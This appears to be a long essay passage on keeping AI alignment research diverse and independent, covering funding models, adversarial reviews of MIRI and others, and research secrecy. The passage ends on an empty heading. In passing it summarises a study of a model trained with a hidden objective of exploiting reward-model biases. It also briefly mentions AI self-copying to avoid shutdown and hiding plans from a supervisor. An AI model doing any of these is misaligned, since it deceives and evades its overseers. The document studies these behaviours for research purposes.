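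If all ten choose the favourite, the chance of success is

0.6 × (1 − 0.8^10) = 53.6%.

A funder who pays six people to work on A and four to work on B gets

0.6 × (1 − 0.8^6) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8^4) = 67.9%.

The four people working on B rightly consider it second best. Their work still helps because the six people on A have already done most of what ten could do. How much the funder gains depends on how confident everybody is.

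| Shared confidence in A | Best division | Success with that division | Success with all ten on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 and 4 | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| 80% | 8 and 2 | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| 90% | 10 and 0 | 80.3% | 80.3% |

Researchers who care about credit could get most of this benefit without a funder. If those on the successful agenda share the credit equally, people leave A when it is crowded, until seven remain on A and three are on B. The chance of success is then 66.9%, only one percentage point below the funder's best. But this only works if researchers are free to move. Outside money makes the most difference when all the salaries are for work on A, because an alignment researcher who sees that hardly anyone works on B can't do much about it.

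### Reserved money, long grants and lotteries

Wu and O'Connor advise against limiting communication and regard funding as one of the more promising ways to keep a field diverse. They would give most of the money to the leading theories and reserve smaller sums for less promising ones. How much to reserve should depend on whether the field needs a correct answer more than a quick one. If there are several funders, each should look at what the others support, and if one spends everything on a single topic, the rest can fund other topics.

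They also recommend long-term grants for groups that stick with an unpopular approach. A laboratory with special equipment can't change topics every year, and it doesn't need to as long as a few groups keep working on neglected topics. Much theoretical work in alignment needs little equipment, but someone who has spent years learning a mathematical framework can't switch easily either. The Alignment Project recommends 6 to 24 months for most of its projects, which is long enough to test a method but probably too short to build a new research agenda.

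People who take on unlikely ideas will usually have less to show for their work, so Wu and O'Connor think it may be fair to compensate them for the risk. A stipend at 70% of an industry salary instead adds a pay cut to that risk.

All of this assumes that the funder knows which options are promising, and Wu and O'Connor admit that scientists often disagree deeply about that. In a bandit model, everyone can count the successes, but in real science people dispute what a result means and whether two sets of data are comparable. Promise is hard to judge in alignment because researchers measure proxies. An evaluator who thinks an agenda is confused will not be persuaded by its encouraging results.

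One suggestion is that funders award some grants by lottery. Reviewers first reject clearly weak proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and choose among the rest at random, possibly with better odds for the approaches they prefer. Random selection avoids reviewers' tendency to choose safe, familiar work. Lotteries suit a field that has time to explore and whose members disagree for good reasons.

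In the ten-researcher example, a lottery comes within three percentage points of the best division's chance of success, and it requires no opinion about the agendas. If the funder tosses a coin to assign each researcher, each has a 10% chance of being on the right agenda and solving the problem. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%, whichever agenda is right. Sending everyone to A does better than the coin only if A has more than a 73% chance of being right. Weighting the draw 60 to 40 in favour of A raises the chance of success slightly, to 65.9%.

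The coin flip does well because there are only two agendas and one of them works. If only one of twenty agendas works, drawing an agenda at random for each researcher succeeds 9.6% of the time, while sending all ten researchers to a favourite with only a 15% chance of being right succeeds 13.4% of the time. A lottery therefore needs a short list, and reviewers who can't imagine how an unfamiliar agenda might succeed will reject it before the draw.

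### Different work with shared results

Both examples support paying people to do different work, but not keeping them apart from the rest of the field. An assigned researcher's extra trials can correct the group only if the others see her results.

Nakajima (2026) separates the two questions with a small model in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*. Eight searchers look for a prize in one of sixteen boxes. Each has a clue that points to the right box 20% of the time, and each may open one box.

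| What the searchers do | Chance that someone finds the prize |
|---|---|
| Pool their clues and all open the likeliest box | 38.3% |
| Ignore the clues and open eight different boxes | 50.0% |
| Pool their clues, choose for themselves and split the prize | 59.9% |
| Follow their own clues in private | 83.2% |
| Pool their clues and let a coordinator assign the eight likeliest boxes | 85.9% |

Eight uninformed people who search in different places do better than eight well-informed people who all search in the same one. Sharing information and assigning each person a direction works best, but only slightly better than private search. People who pool their clues without any coordination do much worse than if they had kept them private. A funder who encourages open discussion but leaves every choice to the researchers could therefore make matters worse.

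The model ends when the boxes are open, but in research somebody then has to notice the discovery, check it and build on it. Nakajima's searchers keep their clues about where to look private, and the argument for privacy doesn't extend to results. The argument also weakens when the clues aren't independent. If all eight searchers had unknowingly taken their clue from one source, they would all open the same box and find the prize 20% of the time.

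Nakajima also considers a reward that pays a searcher only if she alone opened the right box. In every stable arrangement where nobody chooses at random, the eight searchers then open the eight most likely boxes, one each, without a coordinator. An alignment funder could imitate this with prizes for results that no other group was about to reach, though judges would find it hard to establish whether another group was close.

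Keeping outsiders in contact with other researchers costs little compared with their stipends. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $54,543 for an event where the winners of an alignment research contest could meet each other and professional researchers. It also paid $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast in which Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their work. Habryka, who had struggled to follow Kosoy's agenda, had heard that her interview on the podcast explained it more accessibly than anything before. The Alignment Project goes further by giving each project a research sponsor from UK AISI, typically with monthly calls. This gives lone researchers feedback they would otherwise lack, but it also puts staff from one institute in regular contact with all sixty projects.

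### One funder's taste

Researchers who have never met can resemble each other because the same person chose them. The post announcing the Long-Term Future Fund's closure describes its track record as mostly "a reflection of particular people's judgement". It also notes that grantmakers rarely know a field deeply enough to have conviction about overlooked or "low status" ideas, the kind a fund for outsiders is supposed to find.

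The ten-researcher example can show how much this lowers the chance of success. Suppose that a funder's favourite agenda is the right one 60% of the time and she pays all ten researchers to work on it. The chance of success is 53.6%, as before. If two funders with equally good but independent judgement pay five researchers each, it rises to 64.4%, because they sometimes back different agendas. With five funders who pay two researchers each, it is 70.4%. This is higher than the chance under the best planned division, because five separate judgements contain more information than one shared opinion. The funders don't have to value diversity or support agendas they don't believe in.

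The gain disappears if the funders think alike, and the sources of money for alignment overlap a good deal. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI back both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Of the seven Alignment Project advisers named on UK AISI's website, two praise the project's search for provable guarantees. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the first grants. This needn't mean favouritism, since UK AISI checks for conflicts of interest and keeps research sponsors off the final panel. But the advisers' role is to guide the project's research focus, and applicants can see what they like.

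Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining $3.7 million is going to existing applicants or being distributed through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started. The former managers have passed nearly all their open applications to the platform with the applicants' consent, and some of the managers will help evaluate the first round. A reader of the announcement pointed out that in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people giving out the money.

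The platform's method may offset some of this. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to rely on and how much. A project that most evaluators dislike can still get money if one funder trusts an evaluator who ranked it highly. Lightcone Commons has $15 million to $25 million to distribute in the first round, and it could find out how often this happens by publishing the rankings beside the grants.

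## Adversarial review of research agendas

A funder can also check its own taste by asking critics to look for flaws in an agenda. Each critic brings an assigned direction and a new channel to the authors. Whether she also brings a different starting point depends on who chose her. Agreement among critics is stronger evidence when each of them wrote before seeing the others' views.

### The 2016 reviews of MIRI

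In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on risks from advanced AI, considered giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations. The questions it studied didn't always fit an academic subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to judge its answers.

The foundation chose as critics four of its own technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and a separate group of seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI sent them five papers and results that it considered noteworthy. At the foundation's request, it favoured work by newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute. Four of the five items were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities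 to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check.

Two advisers and one or two academics reviewed each written paper. No outside academic saw the fifth item, a result on "logical induction", because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, who worked for the foundation, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was supposed to make AI safer. The advisers finished their reviews before meeting for a day to compare impressions. The foundation doesn't say whether they had read one another's reviews by then.

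On the whole, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The foundation described the total output as what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation gave MIRI $500,000.

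MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion. If that was right, the reviews were a weak test. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed 90% of the time when there has been no progress and 75% of the time when there has. Someone who initially put the probability of progress at 50% should lower it only to 45% after a bad review, whereas a good review would have raised it to 71%. In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms "reasonable" and said they mostly matched its predictions, though it had not been confident in these.

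Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the relevant topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The foundation suggested that he might understand the problem better. He might also have come to share some of MIRI's assumptions over the years. Anyone picking critics for such a specialised agenda faces a choice between expertise and independence, because the people who know enough to judge it have often learned from those who produced it.

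The foundation funded MIRI despite the bad reviews because it considered its own verdict uncertain and counted intellectual diversity in MIRI's favour. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, and the foundation thought it useful for somebody to study how those approaches could fail. In the bandit model, researchers who hear bad news about an option all drop it at once, whereas the foundation kept this one going with a third of the money.

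A year later, Open Philanthropy reversed much of the cut. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. One reason was that an outside machine learning researcher had very positively reviewed the work on logical induction, which no outside academic had reviewed in 2016. Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years. The first round of criticism had a large effect on MIRI's budget for about a year, and the foundation could correct this because the agenda still existed to be reviewed.

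### Arguing in public

MIRI arranged its next large exchange with critics directly with the participants, without a funder as intermediary. In late 2021 it published a series of long written conversations in which its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with researchers including Christiano and Richard Ngo about how hard alignment would be and how suddenly AI would advance. The participants mostly wrote in direct reply to each other, so there was no separate record of what each critic would have said alone.

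The argument left the main disagreements unresolved but produced a testable forecast. Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores. Since Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability, a reader who began at even odds between their models of AI progress should now favour his by about two to one. But the result provides little evidence about whether any alignment agenda works.

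In 2023, critics published unsolicited assessments of several safety organisations, including Conjecture, the company that had hosted Refine. They sent Conjecture a draft, printed its response, and asked some experienced alignment researchers for comments before publication. These checks probably removed mistakes, but readers couldn't tell how many of those researchers would have reached the same verdict independently.

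The critics thought that Conjecture's public research fell below the standard of a workshop paper and often didn't state its assumptions or how confident the researchers were. Conjecture accepted some of this criticism. But the review could do little to change the agenda it examined most closely, because Conjecture had moved to a new one in November 2022. The critics could say much less about the new agenda, since Conjecture was withholding details that it considered risky to publish. They suggested that it share the details with a few trusted researchers outside the company.

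### Eight weeks with an opponent

Critics and authors who argue for only a few hours may misunderstand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tested this by giving opponents two months to argue. In an earlier tournament on threats to humanity, which the institute held in 2022, AI experts considered extinction from AI much more likely than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly over periods of up to two years. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some commentators suspected that the superforecasters had not properly engaged with the arguments.

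*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration the institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out what would change their minds. The organisers chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were people the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this concerned group.

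Everyone made a forecast at the start. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group, and both tried to summarise the other's view. They then looked for cruxes, questions about the next few years whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
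|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics at the start | 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned group at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median concerned participant began with odds of catastrophe about 330 times as high as the median sceptic's and ended with odds about 210 times as high. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the political response to AI that spring, when GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to talk about regulation. The sceptics' median went up while their mean went down, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other group.

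Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the groups had not engaged with or did not understand each other. They found moderate evidence against this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* casts some doubt on that evidence. The concerned group began the summary of its own case by saying that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left this point out when they summarised that case.

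The second explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, accounted for little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

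Different expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% probability to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

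The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested that this might not reflect a general preference, because anyone who expects a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. Another replied that this was probably right, but still took the fact that the sceptics hadn't changed their minds as strong evidence against such arguments, because they had been selected for predicting well. The superforecasters' record covers mostly short-term political questions, so it can't settle the question.

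The participants were arguing about a risk, not a research agenda, but an agenda's critics could have the same problem. Suppose a theorist would give up her agenda only if somebody found a flaw in its mathematics, while her critic would accept it only after seeing it work on a real system. An experiment may then satisfy neither. The organiser of a review could ask both sides in advance what result would change their minds, and fund two tests if the answers don't overlap.

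For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. This deference is reasonable for each person, but it means that eleven participants who watch one another don't act as eleven independent critics.

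Opponents in other fields also rarely win each other over. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 collaborations, most of them in psychology and economics. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many came away with a better idea of when each side's prediction held. One team discovered that a choice in its own analysis had partly caused the contradiction it had reported. A similar discovery would help an alignment researcher who relies on a doubtful proxy, even if she kept her agenda.

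Most participants found these projects harder than ordinary ones but thought the research was better. No one whose collaboration had been abandoned answered the survey, so these reports are probably too positive. Isch and colleagues suggest that journals could organise such collaborations instead of leaving them to chance. The alignment journal that Gietelink Oldenziel has announced plans for could try this. Ordinary peer review would be less useful for assessing agendas because it judges one paper at a time, and an agenda can fail even if every paper in it is sound.

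### An audit with a known answer

Nobody could check whether the critics in any of these cases were right. Marks and colleagues (2025) set up a test that allowed such a check in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever would score highly with reward models, the automatic scoring systems that developers use in training. The model learned to exploit supposed biases in these systems, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes, even where a user would not want it to.

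Four teams then investigated the model separately, without knowing the objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three found the objective. They searched the training data, provoked the model into behaving in revealing ways and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective. Its limited access is a plausible reason, but four teams are too few to be sure.

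This is encouraging evidence for independent checking. The three successful teams had not copied one another, so their agreement was real confirmation. However, they were examining a model, not an agenda. Marks and colleagues had put the flaw in the model and could tell each team whether it had found it. A critic of an agenda may be looking for a flaw that doesn't exist, and if she thinks she has found one, the agenda's authors can dispute it for years.

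The result still suggests that reviewers might find more if they could see failed attempts, raw data and the reasons for abandoning earlier ideas. Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers mostly read finished papers, which puts them in a similar position to the team that could only ask questions.

### Models in which researchers argue

Adversarial review adds communication channels between researchers, so the Zollman effect doesn't support it and, taken at face value, would count against it, though the effect holds only for small communities and hard problems. But the researchers in Zollman's model exchange only results. A simulated doctor who hears that the new drug failed can't object that her colleague gave the wrong dose. In adversarial review, authors and critics spend most of their time on such objections.

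*Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which arguments from one theory can attack those of another. Each theory consists of arguments, which scientists discover by working on it. An argument counts as defended if nothing attacks it, or if its own theory contains a defended argument against each attacker. A scientist judges a theory by how many defended arguments she knows of.

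An agenda might rely on the claim that a human supervisor can check every step of an AI system's work. A rival might object that the system could hide a plan across many harmless-looking steps. Once a researcher learns of the objection, the claim stops counting in the agenda's favour. It counts again if somebody finds a reply within the agenda, such as a method that detects such plans by comparing steps. In this model, the objection gives researchers a reason to look for such a reply, whereas in a bandit model it would permanently lower the agenda's record.

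The simulation has three theories with 85 arguments each, and all the arguments of the best theory are defensible. Each round represents a working day. Scientists belong to groups of up to five, whose members tell each other everything once a week. On the same day, each scientist also has a 30%, 50% or 100% chance of exchanging recent findings with a scientist from another group. A scientist who receives findings from another group loses a day of research. Borg and colleagues ran the simulation 10,000 times with communities of 10 to 100 scientists.

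Borg and colleagues found no Zollman effect. In communities of up to 20 scientists, the amount of contact between groups made little difference. In communities of 30 or more, more contact made everyone more likely to end on the best theory and took hardly any extra time, especially when a rival theory was nearly as good. Contact slowed the scientists down only when reading a colleague's findings took three days instead of one.

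They also simulated scientists who kept quiet about objections they had found to their own theory. Communities of these scientists were clearly less successful than honest ones with the same amount of contact, and only slightly faster. This result is the model's best support for adversarial review, because a critic's main task is to publish objections that the authors missed or would rather not mention.

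The model is weaker evidence that more contact is always good. Even at the highest setting, each scientist talks to one outsider a week, so the community is less connected than Zollman's complete network. The simulated scientists are also slow to leave a theory. They tolerate one that has 90% as many defended arguments as the best, and they may stay with a worse one for ten evaluations, or about ten weeks. This keeps several theories in use after everyone has heard the evidence against them, much as stubborn researchers do in the bandit model. A field whose members drop an agenda after one bad review would not have that protection.

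The replies may matter less than one would expect. When Borg and colleagues removed the habit of looking for a defence after an attack from the scientists in their model, the results hardly changed. They attribute this to the simple way these scientists search, since a good reply may lie in a part of the theory far from the argument under attack. So far, the model is better evidence for the benefit of sharing objections than for that of answering them.

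In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed how Zollman's own model represents a theory's success, how scientists interact and how they choose what to work on. Whether connections between scientists helped or hurt then depended strongly on the circumstances. This removes a general reason to fear more contact between critics and authors, but it doesn't give a general reason to favour it.

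In a later argumentation model of critics who are biased towards their own side, De Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024, *An agent-based model of myside bias in scientific debates*) found that biased communities did worse than unbiased ones. But in Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, mild bias often helped because it kept people testing a method. The results may differ because a biased researcher in a bandit model still produces undistorted data for everyone else, whereas a biased debater affects the arguments themselves.

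In the model of De Tarlé and colleagues, the harm was smaller when equal numbers of scientists started on each alternative, which a funder could arrange. It was also smaller when the scientists shared a filter that removed weak arguments, which they interpret as shared beliefs. So a debate may go better if the opponents agree on what counts as a bad argument, even though such agreement makes them less independent. An organiser who wants a sociologist to criticise an alignment agenda would have to set aside some time before the review for both sides to agree on this.

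### Devil's advocates and real opponents

Few research agendas have as many opponents ready to criticise them as they have supporters, so an organiser may have to ask someone to object. Research on devil's advocacy, in which a person is assigned to argue against a proposal, suggests that this is better than having no critic. In Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, people who received a devil's advocate's critique tended to make better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation.

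A sincere opponent seems to be even better than an assigned one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate in one of three ways. The real dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of further reasons for the view they already held. These were short laboratory discussions, however, and a critic who spends weeks on an agenda may well come to believe her objections, in which case the distinction matters less.

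The finding about further reasons supports a common objection to staged criticism, that it can strengthen belief in the view it is supposed to test. A researcher who defends her agenda in front of critics commits herself to it publicly, which might make her more confident in it. *Deliberation and confidence change* cites empirical evidence that endorsing a claim has this effect. The researcher may also become more confident because the critics found nothing wrong with her agenda.

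The second reaction can be rational, but that depends on how hard the critics tried. Suppose a researcher is 70% confident that her agenda is sound. Diligent critics would raise a serious objection to 80% of unsound agendas and, by mistake, to 20% of sound ones. If they raise none, her confidence should rise to 90%. Perfunctory critics might object to only 30% of unsound agendas and the same 20% of sound ones, so their silence should raise her confidence only to 73%. If she mistakes perfunctory critics for diligent ones, she will be overconfident by 17 percentage points.

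An organiser can test how diligent the critics are by planting a known error in some of the material, as Marks and colleagues planted an objective in their model. If the critics miss it, their failure to find other errors is only weak evidence that there are none. Before assigning anyone to argue against an agenda, the organiser can also look for people who already disagree with it. The dated statements that newcomers write before reading the consensus would help identify these people and their reasons.

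## Withholding and delaying results

Some alignment organisations have deliberately shared very little of their work, which limits what critics can assess. They usually cite safety, because a method that makes AI systems easier to understand or direct might also make them more capable, and anyone can use it once it is published. But secrecy can also make a field's researchers more independent, even if nobody intended it to, because results that stay private don't influence other researchers.

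Permanent secrecy keeps a result from other groups forever. A delay for safety lasts until the people holding the result think releasing it would do more good than harm, which may take years. A delay for independence ends once other groups have had time to answer the same question themselves. Anyone can start permanent secrecy or a safety delay alone and in secret, but a delay for independence works best as an agreement, because the other groups need to know which question to answer and by when.

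### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, two years after the critical reviews of its work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its research private. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls this policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online for free, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings.

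MIRI was trying to replace confused ideas about AI with precise ones, and it couldn't tell in advance what else a precise idea would make possible. It thought an alignment insight might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower limit for a result instead of one rounded number. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so an insight of that kind would be safe to publish. But an insight might also be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Publishing an insight of that kind might speed up work on dangerous systems many years later. MIRI thought this called for caution and "potentially very long delays".

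MIRI also believed secrecy would help its researchers think. Some had been avoiding whole areas because they hadn't yet worked out whether an idea there might be dangerous. When MIRI held retreats and set aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, a researcher could share an idea with colleagues first and consider whether it was dangerous only when somebody wanted to publish it. MIRI added that writing up half-formed ideas took a lot of time and helped few readers.

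In one passage, MIRI comes close to arguing for independence. It observes that people who did early-stage scientific work were often solitary or geographically isolated, and suggests that this made it easier for them to develop a new way of dividing up their subject, because they didn't have to keep translating their ideas into other people's terms. Shimi had a similar worry about newcomers who learn a mentor's assumptions along with his skills. But MIRI wanted to keep an audience from influencing its own thinking, rather than keep its results from influencing other groups, and it considered the gain in focus a minor reason for withholding them. The historical pattern is also hard to interpret, since historians rarely write about isolated people who discovered nothing.

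MIRI expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit researchers and judge their abilities, outside researchers would send fewer useful comments, and donors would have less information for judging its work. The later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely it was that someone would waste effort rediscovering it. On balance, MIRI still expected its research to go significantly faster.

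### Secrecy between colleagues

Some of the secrecy also applied inside MIRI, and began before the announcement. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, written by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, reports that MIRI told staff not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Staff were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects.

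Readers of this account disagreed about whether the rule made sense. One argued that the people who best understand the danger of AI should be able to talk to each other without asking permission, since otherwise they lose the advantage they are supposed to have. Another replied that armies and intelligence services limit what each person knows because even trustworthy people sometimes make mistakes. That is a good reason to divide up dangerous information, but it makes research less efficient. Colleagues have fewer ways to communicate, and they depend on one person to notice that two projects are related. If he misjudges this, two people in the same building may repeat each other's work for months.

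*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a later case, in which a small team worked at MIRI from September 2022 with Nate Soares as a loosely involved mentor. The team worried that Soares's way of thinking was useful for building AI as well as for aligning it, and that it might spread to OpenAI and speed up progress there if they discussed their work with other alignment researchers. Kwa later concluded that the team had too little evidence for this belief and "should have shared more".

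In the discussion of Kwa's account, a team member roughly estimated the risk. The way of thinking had perhaps a 15% chance of being useful at all. If it was useful, it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people without publishing. By these figures, talking widely would have raised the chance of harm from about 2% to 7.5%. The team member had previously put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would triple both chances of harm. An increase of 5 percentage points might justify some secrecy if the harm were great enough, but the team would have to weigh it against the help it went without, which nobody estimated.

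The team may also have been more secretive than necessary. Soares replied that he had made his agreement with one member, Vivek Hebbar, who was supposed to use his own judgement about what to share, and that the others may not have understood this. Another participant in the discussion had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people. Conscientious people will probably withhold far more than a rule's author intended when the rule is vague and the harm they imagine is enormous.

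### The end of the secret programme

Two years after the announcement, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He said neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. The project had looked for a foundation for AI systems that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train today's systems. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the project badly, the domain was too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed. He said he had lost hope partly because progress was slow and he thought the field was working under a deadline.

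It is unclear whether secrecy slowed MIRI's research. MIRI had expected secrecy to speed up the work, then gave up partly because the work was too slow. But most projects this ambitious fail, and there was no open version of this one to compare it with, so it might have gone even more slowly in public.

A clearer drawback is that outsiders can learn little from the failure. If the theory was flawed, other researchers should avoid it, but if the team did the work badly, somebody else should perhaps try again. Soares couldn't tell which was the case, and people who might have helped him find out hadn't seen the work. In the bandit model, researchers abandon an option after they have all seen its bad results. Here outsiders heard only that the results were bad, so a group with the same idea in ten years may have to repeat the whole trial.

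MIRI also decided to stop during the pandemic, when many of its researchers had moved to quieter, more rural places and were living and working in small groups. They reported shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, the biggest being the move away from the secret research. In Zollman's simulations, communities abandon an option fastest when they are small and their members talk constantly but hear little from outside. MIRI may still have been right to stop, and some of its staff kept trying to rescue the work. But because the research was secret, there were no outsiders who might have continued it after the insiders lost heart.

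MIRI next considered housing a more diverse set of projects, with some exchange between them. For a time it let researchers follow whatever directions they thought best, though its leaders had little hope for any of these. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected (MIRI, 2024). By the end of 2024, it had scaled back its ambitions in alignment research and was hiring for communications and technical governance (MIRI, 2024). Secrecy suits this new strategy less well, because an organisation that wants to persuade governments has to explain its reasons in public.

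### Conjecture and the large laboratories

Conjecture, the company that hosted Refine, wrote a policy on dangerous information in its first few months. The policy classifies projects as secret (known only to named people), private (known to a defined group) or public. The chief executive coordinates the system and has access to every secret and private project, but other employees may not know that a project exists.

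Unlike MIRI, Conjecture published its secrecy rules in detail so that others could hold it to them. It also hoped the rules would help organisations work together, because two groups can speak more freely if each knows how the other will treat what it hears. This only works if several organisations have similar policies. Conjecture said that many had been supportive in conversation but none had publicly committed to one. Its critics objected that employees who see only part of the research can't judge the company's strategy or notice its mistakes.

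At the largest laboratories, commercial reasons for withholding results matter at least as much as safety reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that OpenAI and DeepMind were relatively welcoming to basic research before the success of products such as ChatGPT. In the following years OpenAI stopped publishing details of its leading models. Alignment researchers outside the companies may therefore be studying older systems without knowing whether their findings apply to the newest ones.

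MIRI and Conjecture adopted their policies to limit danger, and companies withhold results to protect their products, not to help rivals think independently. An agreement between alignment groups to work separately on one question and publish their answers on the same day would differ from all of these policies.

### Reading without sharing

Secrecy is usually one-sided, because a laboratory that publishes little can still read everything that universities and independent researchers publish. Wu (2022) modelled this situation with a bandit problem in which a small group of scientists, such as those in industry, learn from everyone's results but keep their own to themselves. The withholding group tended to reach the truth more often than the rest. The others had less evidence, so they took longer to settle on one of the two options, and the withholding group learned from the tests they ran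 on both in the meantime. In some runs the community split permanently, with those who shared their results preferring the worse option.

For example, suppose the four researchers from the first section again each run 10 trials of a new method that succeeds 60% of the time, but one of them works for a company and tells nobody her results. She judges the method by all 40 trials, but the other three see only 30. As before, anyone who sees fewer successes than failures goes back to the old method.

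| After one round | If all four share | If one reads but doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| The three who share have dropped the better method | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| The company's researcher has dropped it | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Nobody is testing it any more | 7.4% | 5.3% |

She makes mistakes as often as before, but they are now easier to correct. In 2.1% of cases she drops the method while the other three continue with it, so she can read their new results and return to it. In 4.4% of cases the other three drop it while she continues, and they never find out that they were wrong. The field is less likely to end up with nobody testing the better method, but the company gets the benefit.

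If the same holds in alignment, a laboratory might know that an approach works while outside researchers have given up on it. Governments and smaller developers would then be relying on the worse-informed group. The model may even understate the harm a company can do by withholding results, because the company scientists in it withhold everything, favorable or not. A real company could publish only the results that flatter its systems. Communities in the argumentation model of Borg and colleagues did clearly worse when scientists hid objections to their own theories.

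One remedy would be a law that requires companies to share their research. Companies might then do less research, because they pay for it to learn things their competitors don't know. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring publication only after a set period, or by relying on patents, which protect an invention while making it public. In the example, the three outsiders would return to the better method in all of those 4.4% of cases as soon as they saw the company's first ten results.

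A set period seems more suitable for alignment than patents, since a safety method does the most good if every developer is free to use it. But the period would have to be short, because a finding about one generation of models loses much of its value once developers replace those models. A finding that a widely used system is dangerous shouldn't be delayed at all.

### Four teams and a black hole

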